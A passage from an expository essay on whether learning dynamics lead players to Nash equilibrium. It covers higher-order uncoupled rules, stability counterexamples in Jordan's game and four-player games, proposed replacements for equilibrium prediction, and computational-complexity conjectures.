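Memory can also help without randomness. A higher-order rule gives a player internal variables besides her mixed strategy. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, describe a player who forecasts her payoffs. If $p$ lists the current payoffs of her actions, she keeps a smoothed record $z$ of them and responds to a modified payoff vector:

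$$\dot z=\lambda(p-z),\qquad \text{modified payoffs}=p+\gamma\lambda(p-z).$$

For large $\lambda$, the term $\lambda(p-z)$ approximates the rate at which payoffs are changing, so the player responds to a forecast of her payoffs $\gamma$ units of time ahead. In discrete rounds, a suitable choice of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ gives the optimistic rule that counts the latest payoff twice. The rule is still uncoupled.

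Earlier work by Shamma and Arslan showed that forecasting can lead players to the mixed equilibrium of Jordan's game. With replicator dynamics and a very large $\lambda$, the two eigenvalues responsible for the outward spiral now have real part

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}.$$

The growth rate of a small deviation is ¼ without forecasting and −¼ at $\gamma=2$, so when players look two units ahead, the deviation shrinks about 38-fold per lap instead of growing 38-fold. Forecasts more than about four units ahead make play unstable again. The contradiction in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof disappears because each internal variable adds an entry of $-\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Jacobian.

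In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) generalise this. For any finite game with an interior equilibrium that meets a regularity condition, which almost all games satisfy, some higher-order version of the replicator dynamics converges to that equilibrium when play starts near it. The same rule works in games with slightly different payoffs. They extend the result to players who see only the payoffs they receive.

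However, the right rule depends on the game. In Jordan's game, a two-unit forecast fails if all payoffs are less than half as large. Toonsi and Shamma's 2023 paper proves that every higher-order version of gradient play, in which players move in the direction of their payoffs, fails in some rescaled version of this game. Their 2025 paper presents two four-player games and proves that, under mild conditions on the rule, no single higher-order rule is stable in both. In one game, each player's payoff depends on the next player in a ring. In the other, players 1 and 3 swap the opponents they respond to, which splits the group into two pairs but leaves everyone's payoff table the same. If each player has an even number of actions, the swap reverses the sign of the Jacobian's determinant. Stability requires all the Jacobian's eigenvalues to have negative real parts, which fixes the sign of the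 determinant, so the rule cannot be stable in both games. Tuning the rule therefore requires the kind of knowledge about the whole game that uncoupled players are supposed to lack.

Learners can also reach some equilibria only by using implausible rules. Suppose two players each have two actions and receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Higher-order gradient play can lead them to the equilibrium where both choose each action with probability ½, but only if the rule's internal variables are unstable on their own. Under constant payoffs, these variables could grow without limit and keep a player from settling on the best action. Toonsi and Shamma call such rules "unsuitable, if not irrational" as models of learning. Failing to reach the mixed equilibrium matters little in this game, since it gives each player an expected payoff of ½ and either pure equilibrium gives 1.

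### What is left of Nash equilibrium as a prediction

Milionis and colleagues conclude that Nash equilibrium is an incomplete description of long-run behaviour. Its defenders often say that players will eventually reach equilibrium, but seven decades of research have not found a process that leads there in every game and that players could realistically follow. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is the stronger evidence for this view because it does not need a degenerate game or an unusual definition of convergence. Jordan's game has only one equilibrium to predict, and the players can see each other's exact strategies, yet equilibrium still mispredicts the long-run behaviour of a broad class of smooth learning rules.

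Critics of Nash equilibrium have not settled on a replacement. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, proposed the chain recurrent set. In Matching Pennies under the replicator dynamics, that set includes every profile and so rules nothing out, whereas the Nash equilibrium correctly predicts the time averages. By 2022, Milionis and colleagues considered chain recurrent sets too sensitive to small changes in the dynamics. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, instead define the meaning of a game as a map from the distribution of starting points to the resulting distribution over attractors of the replicator dynamics. This gives a definite prediction in each game, but only for players who learn roughly according to those dynamics.

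The theorems can also be read much more narrowly, as ruling out only convergence in every game. An economist who studies traffic or price competition does not need a rule that works in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled processes converge in two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by eliminating dominated strategies. A player who knows that a game is zero-sum can work out her opponent's payoffs from her own. Whenever regularised learning converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. The theorems also do not show how common the games are in which learning fails to converge.

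The narrow reading correctly describes what the theorems prove, especially the topological one. Biggar and colleagues, two of whom helped prove that theorem, acknowledge that its proof needs both a degenerate game and a demanding definition of convergence. Even in the game of Kohlberg and Mertens, players could move directly to (T, L). But under this reading, equilibrium is no longer the default prediction. Anyone who expects players to reach it has to identify a feature of the game that leads them there, such as a potential or a strict equilibrium near the starting point.

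Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the obstacle in non-degenerate games is computational. They suggest that if players could always compute the next step of a Nash-convergent process efficiently, every problem in PPAD would have an efficient algorithm. The hardness of finding equilibria does not prove this, because a process whose steps are easy to compute might take exponentially many of them. The conjecture is true for the straight-line process, because a single step gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. Biggar and colleagues also prove that if the steps and a function like $V$ were both easy to compute, PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, which most researchers consider unlikely.

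A general proof will need new methods. Biggar and colleagues show that the usual approach, which is to query the supposed process at a manageable number of profiles and compute an equilibrium from the answers, cannot succeed unless PPAD problems are easy. An adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which the questioner could have computed alone, and afterwards construct a convergent process that fits all the answers.
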